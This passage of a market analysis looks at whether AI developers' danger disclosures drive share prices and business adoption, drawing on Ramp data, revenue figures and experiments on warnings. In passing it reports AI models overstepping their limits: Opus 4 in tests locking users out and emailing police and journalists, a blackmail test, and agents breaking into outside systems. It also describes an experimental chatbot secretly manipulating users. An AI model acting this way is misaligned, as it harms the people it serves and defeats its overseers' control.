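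No product came with this news, so it should be a good test of whether investors treat danger as proof of power. Those who do could have concluded that Anthropic had something far better than it was selling. The shares fell 13% during the day and closed 6.5% lower, below the offer price for the first time. The Nasdaq fell 1.5%, about 5 percentage points less.

The cause of the fall was "not immediately clear", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026). A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*, cited high valuations, selling by insiders and competition from cheaper models that anyone can download. A filing the night before had shown that Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, had each sold more than $280 million of shares to the banks. In *Anthropic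 Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, analysts blamed the size of the offering, competition and general doubts about AI, and nobody mentioned safety. There is no good reason to think the report of staff doubts caused the fall.

### The encryption scare

The strongest case for the marketing claim in this period came the following Monday. On Friday 27 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that a major theoretical breakthrough in code-breaking was coming, though it wouldn't endanger systems in use. On Sunday Steve Weis, an Anthropic security engineer, set off speculation by posting a link to the website of a new panel of cryptographers. Weis then said his post was not an announcement, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).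 By Monday the rumour was that an AI developer, probably Anthropic, had broken RSA-2048, an encryption method much of the internet depends on.

The actual finding was far less alarming. Unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack lattice-based cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. The attack is faster than earlier ones only on systems far too large for practical use. The panel of 21 researchers from MIT, Stanford and elsewhere estimated that breaking today's encryption this way would take a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long. An MIT cryptographer said the attacker would need quantum computers "larger than the Earth", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026).

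Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that Monday, while the Nasdaq rose 1.45%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). With roughly 13.3 billion shares, the company gained about $194 billion in market value, more than its entire private valuation in September 2025. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, concluded that publicity alone was enough to revive the stock. A day later, in *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets* (2026), he wrote that alarmed investors had seemingly believed the company could cripple the web.

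The abnormal return was about 14.4 points. The share's changes on the eight other days after the first had a standard deviation of about 6.8%, which gives a t-statistic of 2.1. With so few days for comparison, the threshold for significance is about 2.4 instead of the usual 1.96, so even this gain is not statistically significant.

The timing also fits poorly with Tangermann's explanation. The shares hit their low of $73.85 on Wednesday 25 November and had risen 24% by Friday's close, before the weekend's rumours. Other news on Monday was also good for the shares. Baird published its recommendation that day, and MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* mentions strong revenue and an expected place in the MSCI indexes, which would oblige funds that copy those indexes to buy the shares.

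Most or all of Monday's trading took place before Anthropic published its papers. The Wall Street Journal's report, carried by Hindustan Times as *Anthropic’s AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards*, gave the day's gain while a spokeswoman was still declining to comment. Investors were therefore trading on a rumour spread mainly by outsiders. The first full session after the company's own disclosure was Tuesday's, when the shares gained 4.1%, well within their ordinary range.

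Tuesday's gain is evidence against the view that fear drove Monday's. By then it was clear that no encryption in use had been broken, so if investors had bought shares because they saw the finding as a weapon, some of Monday's gain should have reversed. They may instead have valued the mathematical ability that the finding demonstrates, whether or not it threatens anyone. Earlier in November an Anthropic mathematician had used Claude to solve the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, which could impress people without frightening them.

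On Monday Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to strengthen security and alignment. He proposed that Congress make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their newest models to train successors. After his September essay, investors had sold chip shares and SoftBank, but this time they bought Anthropic. Six weeks is a short delay, and the rumours and index news make Monday a poor test of how investors felt about it. finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Has Risen 4 Days in a Row* (2026) lists two headlines from the German news agency dpa-AFX, one pairing Monday's rise with the delay and the other pairing Tuesday's with the reassurance about encryption. The headlines don't establish that either announcement caused the rise.

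On 2 December Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and other companies called for faster adoption of the new encryption standards. American security agencies said the same day that recent discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to encryption in use. Anthropic's shares reached a record on Thursday. CNBC's closing price of $121.04 is more likely to be right than the $119.68 in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026), which appeared about three hours before the market closed.

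As in the spring, security companies seem to have been the clearest beneficiaries of a warning about hacking. At midday on Thursday, Cloudflare was up 17.1% and Palo Alto Networks 16.9%, about twice Anthropic's gain for the day. Companies that have to replace their encryption will need help from security firms, whoever found the flaw.

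## What customers did after danger disclosures

Anthropic's share price reflects what investors expect customers to spend in future years. Customers' past spending is a more direct test of the marketing claim. If disclosures scare buyers off instead of attracting them, growth should slow or customers should leave.

### Measures of demand and their faults

Revenue matters most to a developer, but companies report it at most once a quarter, and the total combines every product, price and customer. A quarter with a warning usually also has a new model and a price change. User counts come out more often, but they include people who pay nothing, and someone who tries a chatbot once because of a headline counts as much as an engineer who uses it all day. Applicants pay nothing to request access to a restricted model, and a company may ask because it wants the model or because it fears what others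 will do with it.

*AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey of 1,719 people in 97 countries. Nearly nine in ten said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function. This result depends on who answered and how they understood the question, and it doesn't show why an organisation chose one supplier over another.

The Ramp AI Index is the most useful series for this purpose because it records payments by month and supplier. Ramp provides corporate cards and pays bills for businesses, and it examines the transactions of more than 85,000 American firms. Ramp (2026) counts a firm as a developer's customer in any month the firm pays that developer anything. In September 2026, 55.9% of the firms paid for at least one AI product.

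Ramp's index counts a firm with one cheap subscription the same as one that spends millions. The index also misses free tools and AI features built into other software, as the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out, so it is a poor measure of business use of Google's AI. When it launched the index, Ramp (2025) acknowledged that its customers might be more likely than other firms to adopt AI.

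These faults change slowly, so they do little to distort month-to-month comparisons of a single developer. Changes of method are a bigger risk. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reported that 34.4% of firms had paid Anthropic in April 2026 and 32.3% had paid OpenAI. A month later Ramp changed how it tracked the two companies, and its *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) put Anthropic at 41% in May, up 2.5 points, and OpenAI at 39.5%, down 0.1. Those changes imply revised April shares of 38.5% for Anthropic and 39.6% for OpenAI. By the newer method, OpenAI was still ahead in April, the month of the Mythos announcement, and Anthropic passed it in May.

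The Changelog (2026), a business newsletter, reported that the research firm IDC surveyed more than 1,000 organisations in March 2026 and found OpenAI ahead, the opposite of Ramp's April result. Ramp's own March figures still had OpenAI ahead, so the survey and the index may not conflict.

The table gives the shares as Ramp first published them, except for the revised April row and a few figures calculated from the changes that Ramp reported. Ramp often revises the previous month's figures slightly, so the reported changes don't always match the differences between rows.

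| Month | Anthropic | Change in points | OpenAI | Change in points | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | about 8% | | about 32% | | |
| June 2025 | 9.6% | | 33.4% | | Opus 4 card, 22 May |
| July 2025 | 11.1% | +1.5 | 35.1% | +1.7 | |
| October 2025 | 14.3% | +2.1 | 35.8% | +0.3 | Clark's "deeply afraid" essay |
| December 2025 | 16.7% | | 36.8% | | |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | +2.8 | 35.9% | −0.9 | |
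| February 2026 | 24.4% | +4.9 | about 35% | | |
| March 2026 | 30.6% | +6.3 | 35.2% | | Leaked Mythos draft, 26 March |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | +3.8 | 32.3% | −2.9 | Mythos Preview, 7 April |
| April 2026, revised | 38.5% | | 39.6% | | |
| May 2026 | 41.0% | +2.5 | 39.5% | −0.1 | |
| June 2026 | 42.4% | +1.4 | 39.5% | −0.1 | |
| July 2026 | 43.5% | +1.1 | 39.7% | +0.2 | OpenAI admits the Hugging Face attack |
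| August 2026 | 43.8% | +0.3 | 39.8% | +0.1 | Reports on the attack |
| September 2026 | 43.8% | +0.2 | 40.6% | +1.1 | Amodei's essay; OpenAI's second pause |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | +1.1 | 40.6% | 0.0 | Anthropic's prospectus |

### The backlash against Opus 4

The system card that described the blackmail test also reported what Claude Opus 4 did when testers gave it access to a command line, told it to take initiative and showed it serious wrongdoing by the person it was working for. The model often locked the user out of computer systems or sent bulk emails to journalists and the police. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, mentioned this on X when the model launched, and many developers objected to a coding tool that might report them. Bowman deleted the post and explained that the behaviour had appeared in tests with unusually free access to tools and very unusual instructions.

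A company that keeps trade secrets had a better reason to drop Claude over this than over the blackmail, but the Ramp data show no sign that many did. Anthropic's share of firms rose from about 8% in April 2025 to 9.6% in June, and *Business AI adoption grew 2% in July* (Kharazian, 2025) put it at 11.1% in July. June was a poor month for the whole industry. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, who runs the index, told The Information that more companies were cancelling corporate chatbot subscriptions such as ChatGPT (*Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New Leaders*).

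The series doesn't support the opposite view, that disclosures attract customers, either. Anthropic's largest monthly gain of 2025, 3.6 points, came in March, two months before the card. It gained 1.5 points in July, one in August, almost nothing in September and 2.1 in October, according to the monthly posts, including Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*. The October gain coincided with Clark's essay, which could be taken as support for the marketing claim, but by then Anthropic was growing in most months whether or not it had said anything frightening.

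Anthropic could still have lost customers without these figures showing it. It released a better model on the same day as the card, and new customers for the model may have outnumbered those who left over the tests. Ramp similarly attributed OpenAI's 1.5-point gain that August to GPT-5 (Kharazian, 2025, *OpenAI growth rebounds following GPT-5 launch*). The index also leaves out individual developers who pay for Claude themselves, and they may have been the angriest. A firm that kept its subscription but moved its confidential work elsewhere would still count as a customer.

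### Growth before and after Mythos Preview

Anthropic's growth among American businesses peaked in March 2026, the month before it announced Mythos Preview. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* reported a gain of 2.8 points for January. The gain rose to 4.9 points in February and 6.3 in March, the highest on record. The Mythos draft leaked on 26 March, leaving three working days for it to affect the March figure. After the announcement, the gains shrank every month until September.

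Some slowing was due anyway. A product that spreads through a limited pool of buyers usually grows along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer buyers remain. On the simplest curve of this kind, the odds (buyers who have the product divided by buyers who don't) grow by the same percentage each month. If the pool is every firm that pays for AI, Anthropic's odds were:

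- January: 19.5 / (46.8 − 19.5) = 0.71
- March: 30.6 / (50.4 − 30.6) = 1.55
- April: 34.4 / (50.6 − 34.4) = 2.12

They grew by about 47% a month from January to March and by 37% in April. Had they grown by 47% again, Anthropic's April share would have been 35.1% instead of 34.4%. That difference of 0.7 points is too small to show a change in trend, especially since Ramp later revised the April figure by four points. April, the month of the loudest warning in Anthropic's history, therefore looks like a continuation of the months before it. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?*, which reported the March figures, predicted from the existing trend that Anthropic would pass OpenAI within two months, and by the revised method it did.

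The S-curve explains only part of the later slowdown. The odds were about 3.7 in August, 3.6 in September and 3.7 in October, so Anthropic's share of firms that buy AI had stopped growing, although more than a fifth of them still paid it nothing.

Kharazian gave practical explanations for Anthropic's difficulties that spring. Users had faced frequent outages and usage limits, and many were unhappy with Claude's answers. A recent update had tripled the cost of any request containing an image. Uber's chief technology officer announced that Uber had already spent its AI budget for 2026. The usage limits also mean that the marketing claim could still be true, because a company short of computing capacity can't serve all the demand that a warning might create. But a firm that Mythos had impressed could still have bought a subscription, and the index counts any payment, however small.

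Ramp found that the best predictor of whether a firm bought AI was who had funded it. In March, 80% of firms backed by venture capital paid for AI, compared with 64% of those backed by private equity and 45% of other firms, and the gap held in every industry. Among venture-backed firms, 66% paid Anthropic and 59% paid OpenAI. Kharazian thinks venture capitalists spread AI through instructions and group deals for their portfolio companies, and through an expectation that founders will use the latest tools. Such influence from investors would produce rapid growth even if no customers read system cards.

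### When the dangerous model went on sale

The organisations that had access to Mythos Preview that spring were using it largely on Anthropic's credits, so their usage shows little about what they would have paid. Even if they had used all $100 million in credits and Anthropic had counted it all as revenue, it would have been less than 1% of its second-quarter revenue. Fear led 1,200 customers to contact Palo Alto Networks after the announcement, but they were asking a security company for help, not asking Anthropic for the model.

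Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, on general sale in the summer. By then, the US government had in effect advertised the model's power by abruptly cutting off foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos-tier models in the second week of June. Nolan (2026) described the cutoff as a stark example of Europe's dependence on American technology. If customers take danger as proof of power and pay for power, they should have bought Fable eagerly once the government relented.

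Businesses barely used Fable 5. After one month, it accounted for 6% of the tokens (the units of text developers charge for) that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on its models, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. OpenAI's leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for 25% of the tokens businesses bought from OpenAI and 23% of their spending. The firms in this sample were more technical than the usual Ramp customer, so Kharazian thought actual use of Fable was probably even lower.

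Willison (2026) reproduces a different Ramp breakdown, for July, in which Fable 5 accounted for 8.0% of spending on Anthropic and the older Opus 4.8 for 28.0%. The listed models make up only 63% of that spending, so Fable's share of the listed total was nearly 13%, close to Ramp's other figure.

Both Kharazian and Willison pointed to the cost. Fable worked out at roughly $10 per million tokens, twice as much as Sol. Kharazian considered Fable the best model on the market but concluded that the extra performance wasn't worth the price to most firms. Fable is therefore an imperfect test of the marketing claim, since a cheaper version might have sold well. Anthropic had also added guardrails before releasing it, so buyers attracted by its hacking ability couldn't get all of it. But this was the product that the spring's warnings had supposedly advertised, and customers compared its price with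 competitors' as they would for any other software.

A safeguard against Fable's dangers may also have made it harder to sell. Anthropic retained data from customers' use of its Mythos-class models, which some customers disliked. Firms that handle medical, legal or financial records often insist that suppliers keep none of their data. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in thezvi that Anthropic discusses Fable's "data retention issues" in its prospectus, and he listed them first among his reasons for its slower growth that summer.

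### Anthropic's revenue in 2026

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter that began a week before the Mythos announcement. Financial Express (2026) reported the second- and third-quarter figures from the revised prospectus.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Change on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | about $4.8 billion | |
| April to June | $11.56 billion | +141% |
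| July to September | $16.96 billion | +47% |

The first-quarter figure is consistent with the others. Mowshowitz gives revenue of $35 billion for the twelve months to September 2026, which leaves about $6.5 billion for the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 combined.

The warnings can explain only part of the $6.8 billion jump in Anthropic's second-quarter revenue, which is the best available evidence that they increased sales of Claude. Anthropic's run rate was already $30 billion the day before the announcement. That would have brought in $7.5 billion a quarter without further growth, so about $2.7 billion of the increase was already in place. Growth then slowed to about 30% a month, from nearly 50% earlier in the year, and the run rate reached $47 billion by 28 May. Customers were mostly buying Claude's ordinary models, because Mythos wasn't on general sale for most of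 the quarter.

Revenue grew by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, less than in the second quarter in both dollar and percentage terms. Besides the data retention, Mowshowitz lists as possible reasons three Opus releases that people disliked (4.7, 4.8 and 5), an impressive competitor in OpenAI's Astra, and the claim that customers use less AI in summer. Astra went on sale in September, so it could have affected only the last few weeks of the quarter. Kharazian also suspected the summer holidays at first, but decided a month later that the slowdown was not seasonal, because firms were using more tokens without spending more on them.

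Falling prices explain that combination. The average price American businesses paid fell 41% between March and early September, from $1.15 to 68 cents per million tokens, according to Fortune (2026). Firms were also moving routine work to cheaper models. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* describes companies that set a standard model as the default for all staff because it performed well enough and cost less.

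Anthropic's growth was slower in the quarter after the Mythos announcement than in the months before it, by both payments and run rate, which contradicts the marketing claim. Growth slowed again in the following quarter. Neither the economist nor the newsletter writer blamed Anthropic's danger disclosures for the slowdown, though the danger is part of the reason for the data retention.

### After the July incidents

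OpenAI's share of Ramp's firms was already flat when its agents broke into Hugging Face. It fell by 0.1 points in May, and Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) reports the same drop in June. It then rose by 0.2 points in July and 0.1 in August, the first full month after OpenAI admitted the attack. Overall AI adoption rose by 0.4 points in August, so OpenAI did a little worse than the market, as it had for months. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* reports that OpenAI gained 1.1 points in September while Anthropic gained 0.25. Astra reached customers that month, and OpenAI made its second announcement of a pause.

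Customers who wanted a supplier with a clean record would have had trouble finding one. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. According to its prospectus, as reported by Financial Express, four models did so in sessions of roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Comparing the two companies therefore shows only that neither lost many business customers, and can't isolate the effect of an incident.

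The top 1% of firms by spending per employee, which account for about 80% of what businesses spend on the two developers, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August, or by 13% in figures that Ramp later revised. The same firms spent 11.7% more in September, and by October they had reached a record of about $10,200 per employee per month. Token volumes rose throughout, which is evidence against linking the August cut to the attack, because customers who had lost confidence in OpenAI's models would have used them less.

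The weekly figures show a bigger shift in the autumn. Between the week ending 25 September and the week ending 23 October, OpenAI's share of token spending on Ramp fell from 44.2% to 35.1%, while Anthropic's rose from 51.3% to 60.5%. OpenAI's second pause and its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra's release both happened between those weeks. Applying the shares to Ramp's totals gives a drop of about 13% in spending on OpenAI's tokens. But the number of tokens bought from OpenAI rose by about 27%, so customers were paying less for more use rather than leaving.

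Weekly shares are also noisy, so either OpenAI or Anthropic could appear to benefit from its own bad news, depending on which two weeks are compared. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, compared whole months and found that token spending in October grew by 2.1% for OpenAI and 0.5% for Anthropic.

Reports of OpenAI's revenue are more favorable, but they come from people with a stake in the figures. If Bloomberg's unnamed source is right that revenue has risen 70% since July, and the Financial Times' figure of $50 billion for the end of September uses the same measure of revenue, OpenAI was at about $29 billion in July, the month of the attack. That is within the range Rolfes estimated in the spring.

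A rise of 70% in about two months is hard to reconcile with Ramp's records, which show that businesses' token spending hardly grew in August or September. Consumers, foreign businesses and companies that don't use Ramp may account for the difference, or the source may have overstated the rise while OpenAI was raising money. Even so, a company losing large numbers of customers over a break-in would have struggled to give that figure to people about to see its accounts.

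### What buyers seem to weigh

Customers can leave an AI developer easily. Of the firms that paid Anthropic or OpenAI in the spring of 2026, 52% paid both, and 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another supplier, according to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026). Kharazian reported in the autumn that businesses negotiating long contracts were in a strong position and often got discounts. Customers did not visibly leave in large numbers after any of the disclosures, which is more informative than it would be in an industry where changing suppliers takes years.

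The reasons Kharazian hears concern price, reliability and how well a model does a particular job. Engineers told him in 2025 that they were working out which models were best for which tasks. He doesn't cite safety reports as a reason, but he studies spending, so he would be likely to hear about costs. If a firm's lawyers had vetoed Claude after reading about Opus 4, the firm would appear in his records only as one that never paid.

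Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Engineers can test a model on their own code within a day, so they have less need than most buyers to judge its power from a frightening headline. Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Their reasons for buying could matter more to its finances than a change of opinion among thousands of small firms, and an index that counts firms doesn't measure those reasons.

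Customers might instead be attracted by Anthropic's reputation for caution, which Choo of GIC had praised, rather than by alarm. That reputation should help every Claude model, particularly in industries where a careless supplier could do serious harm, whereas alarm about Mythos should have helped Fable most, because it was the model the warnings described.

In March 2026 Anthropic led OpenAI in information (63% of firms against 54%), finance (52% against 46%) and professional services (47% against 44%), while OpenAI led in every other sector that Ramp tracked. Anthropic's reputation for caution fits its lead in finance, a cautious industry, but not OpenAI's lead in health care, which has at least as much reason to worry about confidentiality and errors. The three sectors where Anthropic led also used AI the most, and Claude's strength in programming could be enough to explain Anthropic's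 lead there.

The Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk over its limits on military use. The label publicised the company's principles more widely than any system card, but it also gave customers a reason to stay away. Anthropic then had its record month. Kharazian wrote that businesses had "shrugged it off", which seems more accurate than saying they admired Anthropic's stance, because the company's growth had been speeding up since January. Government contracts made up less than 2% of its revenue.

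xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, grew faster than either of its larger competitors in the autumn of 2026. Its share of Ramp's firms rose by 2.2 points in October to 6.3%, twice Anthropic's gain for the month, again without disclosures like Anthropic's. Kharazian credits a good coding tool, a popular consumer agent and a great deal of computing power, and he compares its path to Anthropic's own.

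## Experiments on whether warnings attract or repel

Businesses kept signing up for Claude in April 2026, but nobody can say how many would have done so if Anthropic had kept quiet about Mythos Preview. Event studies and customer records share this weakness because they record only what happened. An experimenter can create the missing comparison by randomly choosing who receives a warning. In large groups, other differences such as age, income and opinion of AI roughly even out, so if the warned group buys less, the warning is very probably the reason.

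Researchers often report the result as an effect size called d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. With a d of −0.15, the average person in the warned group is keener than about 44% of the unwarned group. With a d of −0.45, that share falls to about a third.

### Cigarettes, sweeteners and violent programmes

The experiments most favourable to the marketing claim are not about AI. Steinhart, Carmon and Trope (2013), in *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time*, showed 71 smokers in Israel an advertisement for an unfamiliar brand of cigarettes. Half saw a version that also warned of the risks of smoking. They could then order packs at $2 each, for delivery either within 24 hours or in three months. In two more experiments, with 74 women who used artificial sweeteners and 76 men who rated a hair-loss drug,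 the delay came between the advertisement and the decision. The values of d below are calculated from the t-statistics in the paper.

| Product and measure | Timing | No warning | Warning | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes, packs ordered | Delivery within 24 hours | 3.00 | 0.75 | −0.7 |
| Cigarettes, packs ordered | Delivery in three months | 0.87 | 5.16 | +0.8 |
| Sweetener, packages ordered | Straight after the advertisement | 5.50 | 0.33 | −0.9 |
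| Sweetener, packages ordered | Two weeks later | 0.80 | 2.92 | +0.7 |
| Hair-loss drug, rating out of 7 | Straight after the advertisement | 4.29 | 3.17 | −0.7 |
| Hair-loss drug, rating out of 7 | Two weeks later | 3.35 | 4.94 | +1.1 |

The warning put people off at first and attracted them after a delay. Steinhart and colleagues explain this by the way people think about distant things, keeping the gist and losing the details. On their account, people lose the side effects but remember that the advertisement gave both sides, which makes the seller look honest. Two weeks after seeing the hair-loss advertisement, men who had read the warning rated the advertisement's trustworthiness at 4.88 out of 7, against 3.35 for men who had not, although the two groups had rated it about equally on the day. In a follow-up, 100 women tried to recall the sweetener advertisement. Judges classed 21% of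 the recollections as general ("I saw a warning") when the women answered within minutes, and 63% when they answered days later.

The experiments had about 18 people in each group, enough to reliably detect only effects of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, and several of the results are barely statistically significant. Some smokers must also have ordered a great many packs, because the group that ordered 5.16 on average had a standard deviation of 7.38. When the researchers described the cigarette advertisement to 23 marketing professors, the professors expected the opposite result. The surprise makes the finding interesting, but it needs to be repeated with larger groups before anyone bases a theory of AI marketing on it.

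Anthropic's case resembled the delayed condition because it warned about Mythos in April and sold Fable 5 to the public in the summer. Businesses barely used Fable 5 then. But when a company chooses software, its engineers look at the price and try the model on their own code, which brings back details that fade from memory after an advertisement.

The warning sold cigarettes by making the rest of the advertisement believable, which is similar to GIC's praise for Anthropic's caution. Critics of AI developers give a different explanation, that danger proves power. That doesn't apply to cigarettes, since nobody thinks a cigarette is better because it causes cancer, but a model that finds flaws in web browsers probably does write good code. In pilot studies, Steinhart and colleagues tried to present the warning as the company's own choice, but most participants didn't believe it. AI developers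 have mostly warned by choice, which could make their warnings more persuasive or more suspicious. Carmon suggests in *Warnings about risky side effects can boost sales* that telling people about the risks of an investment might also make them more likely to buy it, depending on the timing, but none of the four experiments involved an investment.

A second line of research asks whether forbidding something makes people want it. Bushman sets out two rival theories: "forbidden fruit", in which people resist a warning because it challenges their freedom, and "tainted fruit", in which they avoid the thing because they learn that it is harmful. Wren's *Forbidden Fruit vs. Tainted Fruit* summarises three experiments from 1996 in which Bushman and Angela Stack tested these theories using labels for violent television programmes. Warning labels increased interest in the programmes, especially when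 the warning came from an authority such as the US Surgeon General. The effect was strongest among people who dislike being told what to do. A label that added "viewer discretion is advised" attracted more interest than one that only said the film contained some violence.

Bushman and Joanne Cantor later pooled studies across several media and found a smaller and narrower effect: ratings and descriptions of mature content attracted boys and young men between 11 and 22. Few people in that group buy software for large companies. A system card is also like the purely informative label, because it describes a danger without telling anyone to stay away. The restricted release of Mythos Preview and the US government's decision in June to cut off foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models were closer to prohibitions. Foreign customers may well have wanted the models more as a result, but Ramp's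 records cover only American firms.

### Telling people that AI is dangerous

Most experiments on AI warnings measure worry or trust, and hardly any measure purchases. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the largest study, with three preregistered experiments (the hypotheses were published before data collection) on a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing.

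The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They also raised ratings of its ability to cause present harms such as job losses by 0.18 points in the first experiment, but the 0.12-point rise in the third was not significant after a correction for the large number of tests. The headlines therefore made people think AI can do more damage. If readers took danger as proof of general power, they should also have rated AI's other abilities higher, but the evidence that they did is weak.

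One question in the second experiment came closer to testing the marketing claim by asking people how powerful they thought AI was. The article reports no result for it, but someone could probably calculate one quickly from the data Hoes and Gilardi have put online. That result would still describe how the public sees AI in general, not how a buyer compares Claude with ChatGPT.

Warnings of extinction may also move the public less than intended. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI, so they have a stake in finding messages that work, but not in finding that extinction warnings work poorly.

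Even the words "artificial intelligence" can make people less willing to buy an ordinary product. In 2024 Mesut Cicek, Dogan Gursoy and Lu Lu reported six experiments on product descriptions. According to Washington State University's *Using the term 'artificial intelligence' in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024), the experiments involved more than 1,000 American adults, and in one of them everyone read the same description of a smart television, except that only some versions included the term. Mentioning AI lowered people's emotional trust in the products, which made them less willing to buy, and the effect was greater for risky products.

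AI doesn't always repel consumers, however. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports an experiment with 396 people in which purchase intentions were higher when a company assigned moral compliance to an AI instead of a human (5.14 against 4.64 for products with little moral risk, d = 0.42). Neither result transfers easily to Anthropic, whose customers already know they are buying AI. But if the word "AI" alone lowers trust in a television maker, disclosing that the AI had tried blackmail would probably lower it further.

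### Warnings about misbehaviour

In several 2026 experiments, researchers told people that a particular chatbot behaved badly. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Participants saw either no message above the conversation or a banner with one of three messages: that the chatbot was AI, that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, or that it might do so and that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

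The plain AI label made no measurable difference. The two warnings reduced trust in the chatbot's morals (d = −0.18 and −0.16), trust in its performance (−0.11 for both) and willingness to use it again (−0.15 and −0.11). Willingness to use it again is the closest of these measures to demand, and it fell only slightly. The warnings also didn't stop the flattery from swaying people. Customers may likewise think a little less of a model after reading its system card but keep using it as before, which would fit the lack of any visible mass departure from Claude after the blackmail test.

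A more vivid warning does more damage to people's opinion of a chatbot. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful aim. One group had an added interface that pointed out the chatbot's manipulation tactics and hidden incentives as the conversation went on. Their beliefs shifted towards the chatbot's aim 78% less than those of the other participants. They also rated the chatbot as less ethical, less reliable and less well-intentioned, and its advice as more biased.

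Both groups talked to the same manipulative chatbot and differed only in whether they knew what it was doing, so that knowledge made it seem less reliable. This counts against the view that misbehaviour helps to sell a model, since companies want reliable software, though people can find a chatbot unreliable and still think it clever. But these users learned that the chatbot was manipulating them as it happened. A company that reads about a model blackmailing a fictional engineer has not been harmed, and may find the model capable because it carried out a plan. The warning also came from the interface, not from a developer with something to sell.

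The amount of detail in a warning also matters. In a preregistered experiment with 500 people, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared a standard disclaimer with cards explaining specific risks. Participants then read sample conversations about health. The cards reduced trust (d = −0.45), and cards about health risks reduced it further. The disclaimer resembles a risk factor in a prospectus, and the cards are closer to a system card, so detailed test results should put buyers off more than legal warnings do. Trust fell more among people who knew less about AI, which suggests that the engineers who do most of the buying would react less strongly.

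Outsiders' warnings can also discredit a model. In an experiment with 2,144 Americans, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to correct a mistaken belief each participant held about economic policy. They first told some participants that ChatGPT was biased against their political party. This short message made the chatbot 28% less persuasive.

### When people have money at stake

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, simulated a market in which people repeatedly decided whether to hand a task to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. When the researchers revealed how accurate each system was, participants picked better ones but didn't delegate more often. Even with full information, they handed only about 58% of the predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and earned about a fifth less than they could have. Disclosure covered every system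 in that market, but an AI developer that publishes its model's faults while competitors keep quiet could lose customers to models that are no better.

The closest experiment to one on investors looked at crowdfunding, where the public pledges money to a project. *How to Disclose?* (2026) reports that when a project described its use of AI in very positive rather than moderate terms, people were less willing to pledge (3.2 against 4.6) and thought its creator less competent (3.6 against 5.4). They suspected exaggeration. A sober account of a model's faults might make its developer look competent by comparison, but the experiment didn't include one.

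Concealment can hurt a company more than boasting. In *AI-washing* (2025), an experiment with about 400 people, consumers rated a company that used AI while denying it 2.12 on average, against 3.39 for one that truthfully said it used none (d = 0.97). A developer that hides a fault and gets caught may therefore do worse than one that confesses, which would give it a commercial reason to disclose even if disclosure attracted nobody.

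None of these experiments tested how business buyers respond to a developer's own findings of danger. Participants mostly decided alone, within minutes, and often without spending anything. A firm buying software has engineers, lawyers and a finance department, each of whom may respond differently to the same system card. The experiments resemble a fund's decision to buy shares even less, because the fund has to predict what other people will do. A fund manager who finds the blackmail story repellent might buy anyway if she expects customers to be impressed.

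### A direct test

An experiment on people who choose or approve AI software for their employers could separate these responses. All participants would read the same one-page description of a model, with its price, speed and scores on ordinary tasks, and then one extra paragraph chosen at random.

| Group | Extra paragraph |
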